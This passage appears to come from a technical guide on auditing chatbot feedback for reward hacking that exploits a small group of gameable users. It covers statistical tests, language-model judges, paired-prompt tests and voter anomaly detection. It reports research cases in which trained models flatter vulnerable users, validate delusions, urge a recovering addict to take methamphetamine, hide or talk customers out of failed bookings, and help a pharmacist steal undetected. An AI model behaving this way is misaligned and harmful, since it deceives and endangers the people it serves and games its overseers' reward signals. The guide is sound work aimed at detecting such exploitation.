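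In an A/B test, people rarely see both versions, but the auditor can still adjust for how generously each person rated before the test. With five earlier ratings per person and the same ρ of 0.2, this reduces the 677 ratings needed by about 31%, to roughly 470.

Following the same users leaves out new users and anyone who stopped rating between the checkpoints. If the new model drives away the people it treats badly, the remaining raters will look happier than the original group.

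### Testing many segments

Testing many segments calls for a stricter threshold to limit false alarms. The simplest kind, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. With 100 segments, each has to pass at the 0.05% level, which raises the bar from 1.96 standard errors to 3.48. The number of ratings needed from each segment rises by a factor of

(3.48 + 0.84)² / (1.96 + 0.84)² ≈ 2.4

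so a 10-point gap takes about 900 segment ratings instead of 376. Testing 1,000 segments would raise the factor only to 3.1. Trying more segments is therefore fairly cheap statistically, as long as each of them still has enough ratings.

*evalci* offers two corrections that are less strict than Bonferroni when many segments have changed. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value (the probability that chance alone would produce a result at least as extreme) with 5%/100, the next with 5%/99, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method allows some false alarms but aims to keep them to an average of 5% of the segments flagged. If the model exploits a single segment, though, that segment's p-value generally has to meet almost the same threshold as under Bonferroni, so neither method helps much in the case that matters most here.

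Any correction the auditor chooses has to cover every segment tested, not only the ones reported. *evalci* applies its corrections to all comparisons for this reason. If an algorithm searched for the segments, the auditor also has to measure their gains on separate data, for the reasons given in the previous section.

### Testing again and again

Checking the ratings repeatedly also raises the chance of a false alarm. If an auditor checks five times during an A/B test, at equal intervals, and stops as soon as a result is significant at the 5% level, that chance rises to about 14%. Clinical trials have standard rules for this. Pocock's rule uses the same stricter threshold at every check, and with five checks it requires up to 23% more ratings than a single final check. O'Brien and Fleming's rule starts with a very strict threshold and relaxes it later, which adds only about 3%. It suits an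 audit well because a severe exploit can pass even the strict early threshold, and detecting a mild one can usually wait until a later check.

Frequent releases need a stricter significance threshold, because otherwise the audit would produce more false alarms than anyone would keep investigating. A model retrained every five hours, like Cursor's coding model, goes through about 34 releases a week. Testing one segment at the 5% level after each release would produce about 1.7 false alarms a week, and testing 100 segments would produce about 170.

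To allow one false alarm a year across all 100 segments, each test would need a significance level of about 0.0006%. This requires only about 3.7 times as many ratings as a single test at the 5% level. Collecting them in five hours is harder. A developer could pool ratings over a day or a week, but would then measure the average effect of several checkpoints.

These corrections roughly multiply. For a 10-point gap, the classifier's 25% precision, a design effect of 1.8 and testing 100 segments raise the requirement from 376 ratings to about 26,000 flagged ratings, or 400,000 in total. For the 44-point gap, the total is about 20,000. A large product could plausibly collect that many in a short A/B test, but a small one might never collect enough to detect the 10-point gap.

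### Detecting a minority without labels

If no segment looks promising, the auditor can test every user separately and check whether more of them gained than chance would explain. Higher criticism, one such test, checks for a small excess of low p-values without identifying which users they belong to.

The idea goes back to class notes that the statistician John Tukey wrote at Princeton in 1976. A young psychologist runs 250 tests, finds 11 significant at the 5% level and is proud of them. A senior colleague points out that chance alone would produce 12.5. Tukey proposed measuring the surplus with the score

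√N × (fraction significant at 5% − 0.05) / √(0.05 × 0.95)

where N is the number of tests. The psychologist scores −0.43, and Tukey suggested that 2 or more would mean the results contained something real. As Donoho and Jin (2004), in *Higher criticism for detecting sparse heterogeneous mixtures*, point out, there is no need to stop at 5%. They calculate the score at every significance level up to a chosen limit and take the largest value.

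The largest of many scores tends to be high by chance, so the threshold has to be higher too. Donoho and Jin (2015), in *Higher Criticism for Large-Scale Inference, Especially for Rare and Weak Effects*, ran 100,000 simulations and found that a 5% false-alarm rate requires a threshold of about 3.2 for anything from 1,000 to 125,000 tests. They used a version of the score that ignores p-values below 1/N, where N is the number of tests. Without that restriction, a single p-value that is tiny by chance can produce a very large score, and the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate rises from about 4 to about 10.

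Suppose 2% of users are gameable, and every user gives ten ratings at each checkpoint. As in the previous section, the change in one user's ratings has a standard deviation of about 22 points from chance alone, so a 44-point gap is about two standard deviations. Under a normal approximation, a gameable user passes the 1% significance threshold about 37% of the time.

| Users (invented) | Expected below the 1% level by chance | Actual number below it | Score at that level |
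|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10 | 17 | 2.3 |
| 2,500 | 25 | 43 | 3.7 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 173 | 7.3 |

With 10,000 users, the surplus is unmistakable, but more than half of the 173 people are ordinary users counted by chance. The auditor can therefore conclude that some users gained unusually much, but can't identify them. This is the main difference from the Benjamini-Hochberg method, which is meant to pick out individual cases and works best when each one is strong. The audit also needs many more ratings without labels. The middle row takes 25,000 per checkpoint, compared with about 1,000 if the auditor knew the segment. If the gap were only 10 points, the last row would show about 104 people instead of 173, which nobody could distinguish from chance.

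### The detection boundary

Donoho and Jin's theory describes when such a minority is detectable at all. Let n be the number of users, and write the gameable share as n^(−β), so that a larger β means a rarer group. Write each gameable user's shift, in standard deviations, as √(2r log n), where log is the natural logarithm and a larger r means a stronger effect. As n grows, detection becomes possible when r exceeds

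- β − 1/2, if β is between 1/2 and 3/4
- (1 − √(1 − β))², if β is between 3/4 and 1.

Below this boundary, even the best test designed with full knowledge of r and β fails. Above it, higher criticism succeeds without knowing either.

In one simulation, 1,000 of a million cases were shifted by about two standard deviations. About 22,700 unshifted cases would exceed two standard deviations by chance, compared with only about 500 shifted ones, so an auditor would learn little from looking at the highest values. Higher criticism still clearly separated the data with shifted cases from the data without them. When effects are weak, the best evidence is at values about twice the size of the shift, because ordinary cases become rare faster than shifted ones as values increase.

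The theory is much less encouraging close to the boundary, which describes what happens as the number of cases approaches infinity. Donoho and Jin calculated the expected score for a weaker effect on the detectable side (r = 0.05, β = 1/2). With a million cases it was 1.6. With ten billion, which is more users than any chatbot has, it was 2.3, still slightly below the value they used for comparison.

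### Why 2% stops being rare at about 2,500 users

The value β = 1/2 separates what statisticians call sparse and dense problems. When n users each contribute random noise, their total typically varies by about √n. This noise hides the effect of a group much smaller than √n, but a larger group can shift the total noticeably. A 2% minority is sparse with fewer than 2,500 users and dense with more, because 2% of 2,500 is 50, the square root of 2,500. For a minority of one in 300, the crossover is at 90,000 users. The change around these numbers is gradual, since the theory describes trends in very large samples.

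The best test differs between sparse and dense groups. *Global testing under sparse alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) shows that testing only the largest effect is optimal for sparse groups with β of at least 3/4. That method loses power when β is between 1/2 and 3/4, where higher criticism still works. For dense groups, analysis of variance, which adds up everyone's squared effects, is essentially optimal. *Anomaly Detection for a Large Number of Streams* (Stoepker, Castro and colleagues, 2020) notes that if the effects all point upwards, a test of the plain sum is optimal in the dense range, and that higher criticism performs poorly there with realistic amounts of data.

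Most products large enough to worry about have far more than 2,500 raters, which makes a 2% minority dense. But the plain sum is equivalent to the overall mean, so it can't identify the cause of a rise either. That is a problem for the audit but not in the theory, which assumes that nothing else has changed.

Analysis of variance avoids part of the difficulty if the auditor first subtracts the average gain, so that only differences between users remain. However, users differ in how much they like longer answers or a friendlier tone, so a new model with a different style would make gains more uneven without exploiting anyone.

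### Too few ratings per person

Most theory about higher criticism assumes measurements that roughly follow a bell curve, but thumbs ratings are yes or no, and many users give only one. *Hypothesis testing for high-dimensional sparse binary regression* (Mukherjee, Pillai and Lin, 2015) proves that for yes-or-no outcomes, every test is powerless with one rating per user, however strong the effect. Detecting a sparse group takes many more ratings per user than the natural logarithm of the number of users. That logarithm is about 7 for 1,000 users, so the ten ratings in the table above may be too few. For dense groups, more than one rating per user can be enough if the effect is strong.

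The proof covers effects that raise some ratings and lower others, which can cancel in the total. An exploit that only raises ratings would still raise the overall mean, even with one rating per person, but the auditor would again be relying on the average to detect it.

### When the new model is better for everyone

Higher criticism needs a known null distribution, which is the pattern of p-values that would appear if the model had not targeted anyone. In the example above, the auditor expected 1% of users to have p-values below 0.01 because ordinary approval had not changed. But a new checkpoint usually changes approval for many people.

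Suppose instead that the new model raises everyone's approval by 5 points and exploits nobody. With 10,000 users and ten ratings each, about 180 people would pass the 1% level, compared with the 100 expected by chance if approval had not changed. That is more than the 173 who pass when the model exploits 200 people, so the auditor would wrongly report strong evidence of a hidden minority.

The obvious fix is to measure each user's gain relative to the average gain. Donoho and Jin's 2015 review follows a suggestion that the statistician Bradley Efron made for gene data, where the expected and observed null distributions often differ. They subtract the mean of the observed scores from each score, then divide by the standard deviation of the observed scores. This works well when the affected cases are too rare to influence the mean or standard deviation.

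In the example with 10,000 users, the exploited 2% raises the average slightly and widens the spread by about 4%. After the adjustment, about 134 people pass the 1% level instead of 173, so the surplus over the 100 expected by chance falls by more than half. A larger share of the surplus remains at stricter levels. At the 0.1% level, about 27 people pass, compared with 10 expected by chance, and higher criticism would detect this because it searches across levels. The adjustment could still hide a weaker exploit.

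Shuffling the data can replace a theoretical null distribution. Stoepker and colleagues move observations at random between data streams, recalculate higher criticism each time, and count how often the shuffled data score as high as the real data. They tested settings for the method on 1,000 simulated streams of 48 observations each, with 12 streams affected, and found that it generally performed almost as well as a test that used the true null distribution.

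An audit would treat each user as a stream, but the method assumes that all ordinary streams behave alike, whereas users differ in generosity. The auditor would have to model those differences first and shuffle what remains. Shuffling is also useless with one rating per user, and the researchers expect that dense groups would require much longer streams. The auditor could instead shuffle each user's ratings between the two checkpoints, which would account for generosity. But this simulates the case where nobody's approval changed, so a general improvement would still trigger the alarm.

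The method of Donoho and Kipnis (2020), in *Higher Criticism to Compare Two Large Frequency Tables*, may be a better starting point for hearts. It compares two sets of counts without requiring the underlying rate for any category. In this audit, each user would be a category. Suppose a user sent equal numbers of messages to both versions and gave one heart to the old version and nine to the new. If nothing had changed, each of the ten hearts would have been equally likely to go to either version, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. This calculation doesn't depend on how often the user gives hearts.

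It also suggests a way to allow for a general improvement. If hearts rise by 28% overall, as they did at Meta, the new version should receive about 56% of each user's hearts instead of 50%, and the auditor can test each user against that figure. This works only if the improvement raises each user's rate of giving hearts by about the same proportion.

When counts are high, allowing for unknown baselines doubles the detection boundary for r because the old rate has its own error, which is also why the power formula contains 2p(1 − p). The effect is much larger when counts are low. A user who gave no hearts to the old version and five to the new has a p-value of about 6%, so nobody with five hearts or fewer can reach even the 5% level. At Meta's average of one heart per 1,000 messages, almost every user would have too few hearts to reach it.

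## Telling exploitation from better service

Suppose the small group in the running example, whose approval rose from 50% to 95%, writes to the chatbot in Tagalog. The old model often replied to them in English, and the new one replies in fluent Tagalog. They are 2% of users and account for 48% of the reward gain, as an exploited group would, but their gain comes from better service. A fix for people who use screen readers would produce the same pattern. A developer who blocked every concentrated gain would therefore block the improvements that neglected groups most need.

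Collecting more ratings makes the auditor more certain that the group's approval rose, but no more certain why. To find the reason, the auditor needs evidence from outside the ratings, either another measure of the replies' quality or experiments on the policy.

### Comparing the reward gain with a quality gain

If ratings in a segment rose because the replies got better, an independent quality score should have risen too. The comparison is easiest when both measures use the same scale. For example, reviewers can mark each reply acceptable or unacceptable, which gives a percentage to compare with the approval rate. The auditor subtracts the segment's quality gain from its reward gain, then subtracts the same gap for all other users:

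excess gap = (segment's reward gain − segment's quality gain) − (others' reward gain − others' quality gain)

The second bracket corrects for biases in the quality score. For instance, language models that judge replies tend to favour long ones, so a new policy that writes longer ones may seem to improve for everybody. In the table below, this bias adds 5 points to every quality gain.

| Segment (invented figures, in points) | Reward gain | Quality gain | Gap | Excess gap |
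|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tagalog speakers, served better | 45 | 43 | 2 | 7 |
| Gullible users, flattered | 45 | −15 | 60 | 65 |
| Everyone else | 1 | 6 | −5 | – |

The first two groups have identical reward gains, and only the quality scores distinguish them. The flattered group's quality gain is 21 points lower than everyone else's. If about 60% of replies are acceptable, detecting this difference takes roughly 85 scored replies from the segment at each checkpoint, by the power formula from the previous section. Reviewers can score replies that nobody rated, so having few ratings is less of an obstacle. The sample should include rated replies too, in case they differ from unrated ones.

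Poor segment labels hurt detection here as much as they do with ratings. If only a quarter of the segment is gameable, the excess gap shrinks from 65 points to about 16.

The auditor can also keep the prompts the same by having the old and new checkpoints answer messages that the segment sent before the new checkpoint existed, and scoring both sets of replies. Any difference in quality then can't come from a change in what people ask. This works best for the first reply in a conversation, because later messages were responses to what the old model said.

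A large excess gap can appear without exploitation if the score works badly in one segment. Reviewers with weak Tagalog might miss most of the improvement, and reviewers who dislike role-play might mark down replies that its fans rightly enjoy. The auditor should check the score inside the segment, for example by asking fluent speakers to mark a sample. A small gap can also mislead, because reviewers may miss the same problems that raters miss. For example, a reviewer who sees only the conversation will accept a false booking confirmation for the same reason the customer did.

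### Experts, follow-up ratings and outcomes

Expert review is the obvious way to score replies when the segment is small. A therapist could read 170 replies about gambling or drinking in a few days, but doing this for 1,000 candidate segments would be impractical. The expert shouldn't know which checkpoint wrote a reply or how the user rated it, but should see the information the policy had about the user, since some of the harm may depend on it.

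A developer can also ask the same users for a second rating a week later. This would catch the false bookings, since a traveller who arrives at a hotel and finds no reservation will give a lower rating. It would probably catch some bad personal advice too. Sharma and colleagues found people who sent their partners or relatives messages drafted by Claude and regretted it almost immediately.

Follow-up ratings are less effective at detecting exploitation when users have been led into false beliefs. In the same study, some users acted on conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, by ending relationships or sending confrontational messages, and most of them said they still believed the theories instead of expressing regret. They might well give a second thumbs-up. People who have abandoned the product may not answer at all, so the developer should also compare how many users respond under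 each version.

An auditor can check some outcomes without asking anyone's opinion, such as whether a booking exists or whether code runs. In the action-advice simulation, the software recorded whether each simulated user went on to take the harmful action, so the researchers could measure the damage without judging the chatbot's words. Most conversations about personal troubles leave no such record. Return visits are easy to count but are a poor substitute, because a user who has become dependent on a chatbot also comes back every day.

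Finally, a developer may want to use an existing reward model as the quality score because it takes little compute to run. If that model learned from the ratings under audit, it isn't independent. Even a conventional one may not detect the harm. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model on 360 artificial prompts, sampling 32 replies to each and using the model to select the highest-scoring reply from larger and larger sets. The share of selected replies that were distorting barely changed as the sets grew. Used as an independent quality score, such a model might show no loss when a policy began to give these replies to a vulnerable group.

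### Language models as judges

Most large audits will have to use a language model as the judge, because people can't read enough conversations. Williams and colleagues tested this by using GPT-4o-mini to filter harmful conversations out of the training data. It worked fairly well in therapy-talk and political-questions, where the conversations it passed were much less harmful than average. In booking-assistance and action-advice, problematic behaviour was still common among the conversations it passed.

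The failure on bookings surprised the researchers because the judge could see the error messages hidden from the customer, and its instructions gave hiding an error as an example of deception. But the assistant had learned to talk customers out of the booking, for example by asking whether they were sure about visiting New York in such weather, and each such message looks harmless by itself.

These results need some care because GPT-4o-mini also supplied most of the measurements of harm. Its success in therapy-talk partly reflects one model's consistency under different instructions. The failure in action-advice is better supported, since the simulation recorded what users did. To measure behaviour in the booking task, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini label specific acts, such as mentioning the error, lying about it or discouraging the booking. The same model missed much of this behaviour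 when its task was to decide whether a conversation was harmful, so an auditor will probably do better with narrow questions than with a general one.

*CogManip* (2026) is one source of narrow questions. It scores 13,000 simulated dialogues, generated with 13 models, from 0 to 10 on each of 15 manipulation strategies. People annotated 300 of the dialogues. *The Hidden Puppet Master* (2026) separates identifying manipulation from judging whether it is wrong. This suits an audit because a judge can report that a reply left out the risks of a decision, while a person decides whether the omission was acceptable.

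Newer models are much better at the related task of detecting reward hacking, which is behaviour that scores well on a test without doing the intended job, such as rewriting a program's tests so that they always pass. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined 11 public datasets of such behaviour and tested how well six language models could tell hacking from honest work in about 5,000 transcripts. It measured performance with AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random hacking example as more suspicious than a random honest one; guessing gives 0.5. The best detector, Qwen 3.5 Flash, scored 0.962. It classified 93% of transcripts correctly and wrongly flagged 3.5% of the honest ones. The choice of model still mattered, as GPT-5 Nano scored 0.817 and wrongly flagged 35% of honest transcripts. The six did not include the strongest models of 2026, which may do better.

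The benchmark has no category for manipulating users, so these scores don't directly apply to an audit. Sycophancy, the closest category, appears only as multiple-choice questions. A small model, Qwen3.5-4B, scored 0.587 on that part of the benchmark without special training. Training on multiple-choice examples raised this to 0.999 but reduced the model's score on ordinary transcripts from 0.783 to 0.492, slightly worse than guessing. A detector trained on old cases of flattery might similarly learn their format and miss a new exploit.

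Four of the detectors were also 11 to 16 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long tool-use transcripts, and the share of hacks they caught was 25 to 28 points lower. Quan and colleagues caution that these datasets differ from the others in several ways, so length and tool use may not be the cause. Still, a booking assistant produces transcripts like these, and Williams and colleagues saw their judge fail on similar ones.

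Privacy rules may force an auditor to show the judge excerpts instead of whole conversations. This can work if a good model selects the excerpts. Qwen 3.5 Flash scored 0.977 on complete transcripts, 0.958 on excerpts it selected itself, and 0.879 on excerpts GPT-5 Nano selected.

Fortunately, a judge doesn't have to be right about every conversation to be useful in an audit, which compares rates. If the judge's errors stay constant, then

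measured change in harm = (share of harm it catches − share of good replies it wrongly flags) × real change in harm

A hypothetical judge catches 70% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of good ones. If harmful replies in a segment rise from none to 40%, the share flagged rises from 5% to 31%, which is easy to notice. But the judge's error rates can change. If the policy moves from lying to subtle nudging, as the booking assistant did, the judge may catch a smaller share of harmful replies just as they become more common. Having people regularly check replies that the judge passed would help reveal this.

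Running a judge twice is a weaker check. *Stability vs. Manipulability* (2026) found that language-model judges gave stable verdicts when prompted again neutrally, but often reversed them when challenged, especially by someone claiming authority. A developer who wants to release a model shouldn't be able to keep challenging the judge until it gives a favorable verdict.

### The paired-prompt test

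The quality comparison may show that a segment gets worse replies, but those users might ask harder or riskier questions. A paired-prompt test rules out that explanation by changing only the cue about the user. If the harmful replies vary with the cue, the policy is treating people differently because of it.

The two versions of Mateo, the kitchen worker, are a pair of this kind. Williams and colleagues built a stricter pair, in which a man three days off methamphetamine has the same history and sends the same message in both versions. The trained model tells him to take the drug when his notes describe him as trusting the therapist absolutely, and challenges his belief that he needs it when they describe him as willing to examine his addiction.

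An auditor should also run the model without any stored notes, as the researchers did, because comparing only two versions can't show which one is abnormal. In the researchers' check, the model behaved properly without notes, and its output even included a statement that recommending drugs was never excusable.

In a real audit the test would run as follows:

1. Take a sample of messages that users sent before the new checkpoint.
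2. Make two versions of each, with and without the cue.
3. Have the policy reply to both.
4. Give the replies to a judge that doesn't know which version had the cue, and have it mark each one harmful or not.
5. Count the pairs in which only one reply was harmful, and see whether it was usually the one with the cue.
6. Repeat the test on an older checkpoint.

Comparing two replies may make the judge's work easier. Quan and colleagues cite a finding by Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian that judges detected more reward hacking in coding transcripts when they saw contrasting examples together. The auditor could show the judge both replies in random order, as long as the prompts the judge sees don't reveal which version had the cue.

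Giving users different replies can be good service. A beginner should get a slower explanation, and someone whose father has just died should get a gentler one. The cleanest cues to test are those that shouldn't affect the right answer, such as a favourite colour in a question about medication. If a user seems gullible, the model should, if anything, be more careful. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test of chatbots with memory, makes a similar distinction by defining sycophancy as personalisation that puts agreement with the user above objectivity or accuracy. Some of its questions refer to plausible but false memories of the user's past, to see whether the model goes along with them. Such questions have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's taste.

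For the Tagalog speakers, the auditor could translate a question into English and compare the two replies. If the Tagalog reply has become as accurate as the English one, the group is getting better service. If the Tagalog reply agrees with a mistaken user and the English reply corrects them, at least part of the gain comes from something other than better service.

Unusual behavior with one profile isn't enough to establish targeting, because a model may react to having any profile. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* (2026) tested 1,000 questions that had produced sycophantic replies, each under 20 conditions. The bias was specific to a particular profile in 5.5% of cases and a general tendency in 57.8%. In a separate test, reversing the preference stated in the profile made 94.8% of replies switch to the opposite side. So a stated preference can strongly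 influence which side the model takes even when the model tends to agree with every user.

*From Preference Data to Personalization* uses a factorial design that independently varies whether the profile matches the user and whether earlier conversations reveal a personality or are purely analytical. An auditor could also add an irrelevant profile. If the policy flatters people whose notes mention a divorce but not people whose notes mention an equally long list of hobbies, the divorce is a more plausible cause than the length of the notes.

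The audit needs the older checkpoint because personalisation can affect models for reasons unrelated to the training under audit. Memory profiles already make some finished models more agreeable, though *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) found no such increase in Llama 4 Scout. If the older checkpoint shows the same difference between the two versions of a prompt, the new round of training didn't create it. The users may still need protection, but the difference can't explain the new reward gain.

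### How many pairs the test needs

Pairs in which both replies are harmful, or neither is, provide no evidence that the cue matters. The useful ones are discordant pairs, in which only one reply is harmful. Let b be the share of all pairs in which only the reply with the cue is harmful, and c the share in which only the other reply is. Random variation in the model's replies produces discordant pairs in both directions, so the question is whether b exceeds c by more than chance. McNemar's test answers it. For 80% power at the 5% level, the number of pairs is roughly

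n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (b + c)/(b − c)²

With b = 5% and c = 1%, the test needs about 290 pairs, or 580 replies. Only about 17 of those pairs would be discordant, so an exact version would need slightly more pairs.

Finding the same exploit in the ratings would take far more data. In the earlier illustration, flattery raised a gameable rater's approval by 0.5. A policy that flatters these raters in an extra 4% of conversations therefore raises their approval by only 2 points. Detecting that takes about 9,400 ratings from the segment, or 470,000 in total if the segment supplies 2% of ratings. The paired-prompt test needs no ratings, and the number of pairs it needs doesn't depend on how rare gameable users are, because the auditor creates as many examples of them as the test requires.

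| Version of the test (invented rates) | Pairs needed |
|---|---|
| One cue, 5% against 1% | about 290 |
| The same, with judging errors that raise the rates to 9% and 5% | about 690 |
| The same as the first row, compared with an old checkpoint where both rates are 1% | about 390 at each checkpoint |
| 100 cues, with a Bonferroni correction | about 700 for each cue |

The last row comes to 140,000 replies. Generating them takes a modest amount of computing for a company whose chatbot writes millions of messages a day, although the judge must read them all. The pairs should come from many different conversations, because 290 variations on ten stories provide much less independent evidence.

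A test of first replies would miss cues that appear only after the conversation has begun, as in the simulation with identical openings. To detect them, the auditor would need to write two different second messages, or have a language model play both users, and then score the later replies.

### Searching for the cue

The test's main weakness is that the auditor has to guess which cue the model uses. A test that varied gullibility could easily have found nothing in the simulated model that had learned to use red as its cue.

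If the audit has already found a suspicious segment, the auditor can take all the stored notes the policy sees about its members and attach them to ordinary users' questions. If the replies become harmful, some part of the notes is responsible, and the auditor can test each half separately, then keep splitting the half that still produces harmful replies. With 16 notes and a single cue, this takes four rounds. The search can fail if the policy responds to a combination of notes, or to a writing style that appears in none of them. Nobody seems to have tried this procedure on a model trained to target users, but it follows directly from how the paired test works.

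An auditor could also ask the model about its behavior. When Williams and colleagues told one trained model that it had given other people the opposite advice, it said that it had tailored its replies to the user's need for validation and defended doing so. In other cases the model refused to continue. An admission might suggest a cue to test, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that the model isn't exploiting some users.

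Another approach infers what training rewarded from how the model's behaviour changed. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) collect replies from a model before and after training, then train a scorer to pick the newer model's reply out of a set of older ones. High scores indicate the qualities that training seems to have rewarded. They split this score into features that a person can inspect, and look for those that contribute unusually much in known cases of reward hacking. They report over 90% precision in identifying such features.

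This could help if the features showed that training had rewarded encouragement after any mention of loneliness, for example. But the method needs examples of the hack in advance, and the tests covered long-winded answers, excessive refusals and an artificially over-optimised reward, but not manipulation of users. An auditor might use the suspicious segment's worst replies as the examples. The scorer would also need plenty of prompts from that segment, because if the policy has changed in only 2% of conversations, a random sample will contain few examples of the change.

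In the closest published test for behaviour that depends on a trigger, the auditor plants the trigger and so doesn't have to guess it. *Behavioral Canaries* (Chen, Yuan and Kairouz, 2026) tests whether a company has secretly trained on users' documents. The auditor puts a rare marker in some documents and gives feedback that favours an odd style, such as a particular string of emojis, only when the marker is present. If the company uses the documents in reinforcement learning, the policy should become slightly more likely to use that style when it sees the marker.

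The team trained 100 policies on each of two datasets, half with the documents and half without. When 1% of the training examples carried the marker, the test detected 67% of the policies trained with the documents on one dataset and 60% on the other. It also wrongly flagged about 10% of the policies trained without them. The first figure has a wide uncertainty range, from 33% to 77%. These results show that reinforcement learning can produce measurable behavior tied to a rare cue, but even an auditor who knows the exact cue may miss the behavior if it is weak.

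Chen and colleagues measured how much the marker raised the probability that the policy assigned to the emoji string, rather than waiting for the odd style to appear in full replies. A developer can do the same with a flattering sentence, and may detect a growing tendency to flatter before flattery is common in the model's replies.

A developer could also plant a cue by inventing raters who have a rare, harmless trait and reward a harmless quirk, such as ending replies with a proverb. If the policy learned to use proverbs only with people who had that trait, this would show that its training can target a group of that size. The developer could then check whether the rest of the audit detects the planted behavior, though this test wouldn't find an existing exploit.

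### Overruling a sincere rating

Both tests require a reviewer to decide that a reply was bad even though the user sincerely liked it. The reviewer usually knows much less about the user's life than the user does.

One argument for deferring to the user is that people are entitled to their own values. Sharma and colleagues argue that people have to discover their values for themselves. They warn that even a well-intentioned AI risks disempowering people if it substitutes its own judgments for theirs. They also allow that the high ratings for such conversations might reflect a lasting human wish to defer to AI. Someone exhausted by decisions may want a chatbot to word a difficult message for them, and may still be glad of it a month later.

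The audit can also be unfair, because a quality score reflects the tastes of whoever wrote it or supplied its training data, and the audit applies it most closely to small groups with unusual ratings. If reviewers trust the ratings of confident, articulate users but discount those of lonely ones, they disrespect the lonely users on top of any harm the model has done them. Reviewers could also undo a real improvement for the neglected language group, leaving it poorly served again, because they didn't understand why people liked the change.

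The case for overruling a user's rating is strongest when the user lacked a fact. A customer who gives a thumbs-up to a false booking confirmation wants a booking, and would withdraw the rating on learning that there isn't one, so overruling it respects the customer's values. Regret is a similar reason to overrule a rating, though it isn't always obvious that the user's later judgment is wiser than the earlier one.

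The interests of people other than the user matter too. In one of the simulations by Williams and colleagues, a pharmacist with a gambling habit is considering taking medication from work to sell. The trained model calls this plan clever and advises her to watch the inventory so that nobody notices. Her approval isn't enough to show that the reply was good, because the plan also affects the pharmacy and its patients.

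Another objection to simply deferring to users is that a thumbs-up is one person's opinion of one reply, but in training the developer uses it to decide how the model will treat other people. A user who mentions a divorce and enjoys having their plans praised hasn't agreed to such praise on behalf of everyone else who mentions one. Respecting that user's choice might justify flattering them when they ask for it, but it doesn't justify flattering strangers who resemble them.

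The hardest cases involve beliefs that no evidence could settle. In some of the severe distortions in the study by Sharma and colleagues, Claude confirmed that a user was a prophet or a divine being. The users sought this validation, and a reviewer who marks the reply as harmful may seem to be ruling on a religious question. The reviewer can avoid that by judging only whether Claude had grounds for its claim. Claude had no way to know that anyone was a prophet, so confirming it in capital letters was a bad answer whatever one thinks about prophecy. The argument for deferring to the user is weaker still if the user may be in a mental health crisis, and the researchers put immediate safety ahead of empowerment.

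An auditor can reach a finding without resolving every such dispute. Reviewers can record whether they marked each reply as bad because it contained a false statement, hid a risk, or harmed someone else, or only because they disagreed with what the user wanted. The auditor can then recalculate the excess gap without the replies marked only for disagreement. If most of the gap remains, the finding doesn't depend on the reviewers' values. If it disappears, the reviewers and a few percent of users want different things from a chatbot, and the developer has a reason to talk to those users before discounting their ratings.

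## Anomaly detection over the feedback data

Segment tests can find gameable raters only if the auditor has thought to group them together. An auditor can also test raters one at a time for unusual ratings. Most published tests of this kind come from leaderboards that rank chatbots by public vote, where the main worry is cheating. These tests are a useful starting point, but the auditor has to adapt them because gameable raters don't cheat.

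### Chatbot Arena's test for unusual voters

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The paper *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng et al., 2024) describes a test that compares each person's votes with earlier votes on the same two models.

A vote counts as 1 if the person prefers the second model in the pair and 0 if they prefer the first. Each new vote gets a p-value:

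p = (1 + number of earlier votes at least as high) / (1 + number of earlier votes)

Suppose 200 of 1,000 earlier voters preferred the second model. Another vote for it has a p-value of 201/1,001, or about 0.2. A vote for the first model, coded as 0, has a p-value of 1 because every earlier vote was at least 0.

One unpopular vote means little, so the test combines a person's p-values by a method that the statistician Ronald Fisher devised. After j votes, it calculates

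M = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln pⱼ)

and flags the person if M exceeds a threshold from the chi-squared distribution with 2j degrees of freedom. Someone who chose the unpopular model in ten comparisons like the one above would have an M of about 32, just below the threshold of 35. After 20 such votes, M would be about 64 and the threshold about 60, so the test would flag them.

The test checks each person at five randomly chosen points between their first vote and their hundredth. Random timing makes it hard for a cheat to behave well just before a check. To allow for the repeated checks, each one uses a fifth of the permitted false-alarm rate, α. (The thresholds above are for α = 0.1.)

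To try out the test, Chiang and colleagues picked 25 anomalous users by hand, such as people who had typed "hi" 100 times or entered garbled text. They compared them with 25 normal users who had each cast at least 50 votes. At α = 0.1, the results were:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Anomalous users | 13 | 12 |
| Normal users | 1 | 24 |

The test flagged 14 users, 13 of whom were anomalous, but missed 12 of the 25 anomalous users. The researchers describe this as "90% true positive", which matches the share of flags that were right (13 of 14). The true positive rate usually means the share of anomalous users caught, which was only 52%. The researchers found that the users the test missed had behaved abnormally only some of the time.

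Flags would also be less reliable in a real population, where far fewer than half of users are anomalous. If 2% of users were anomalous, and a test caught 52% of them but wrongly flagged 4% of everyone else, only about one in five of its flags would be correct. The 4% is very uncertain because it comes from a single user.

The formula also gives every vote for the first model in a pair a p-value of 1, so someone could choose the first model every time, however bad it was, without raising M. A two-sided test would fix this. For thumbs ratings, a one-sided test may be enough, because an auditor looking for exploitation mainly cares about unexpected approval.

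Finding earlier votes to compare with is a harder problem. Chatbot Arena has many votes on each pair of models, but a chatbot product usually has at most one rating of each reply, from the person it was written for. An auditor would have to estimate how likely other people would be to approve a similar reply.

Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SciArena*, nevertheless use the same test on a site where researchers vote on answers about scientific literature, and they count public votes only from people who pass. They also reviewed a sample of votes from the research community by hand. Of the 133 votes they felt able to judge, they thought 12 were wrong and another 23 were debatable. This gives a rough idea of how noisy even expert volunteers' votes are, but it doesn't measure how well the test works.

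### Detecting deliberate manipulation

*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) proposes a related test. The test uses past votes to estimate how likely a normal user would be to cast each of a person's votes, then multiplies those probabilities. It also simulates many normal users and flags the person if fewer than 1% of them have voting records at least as improbable.

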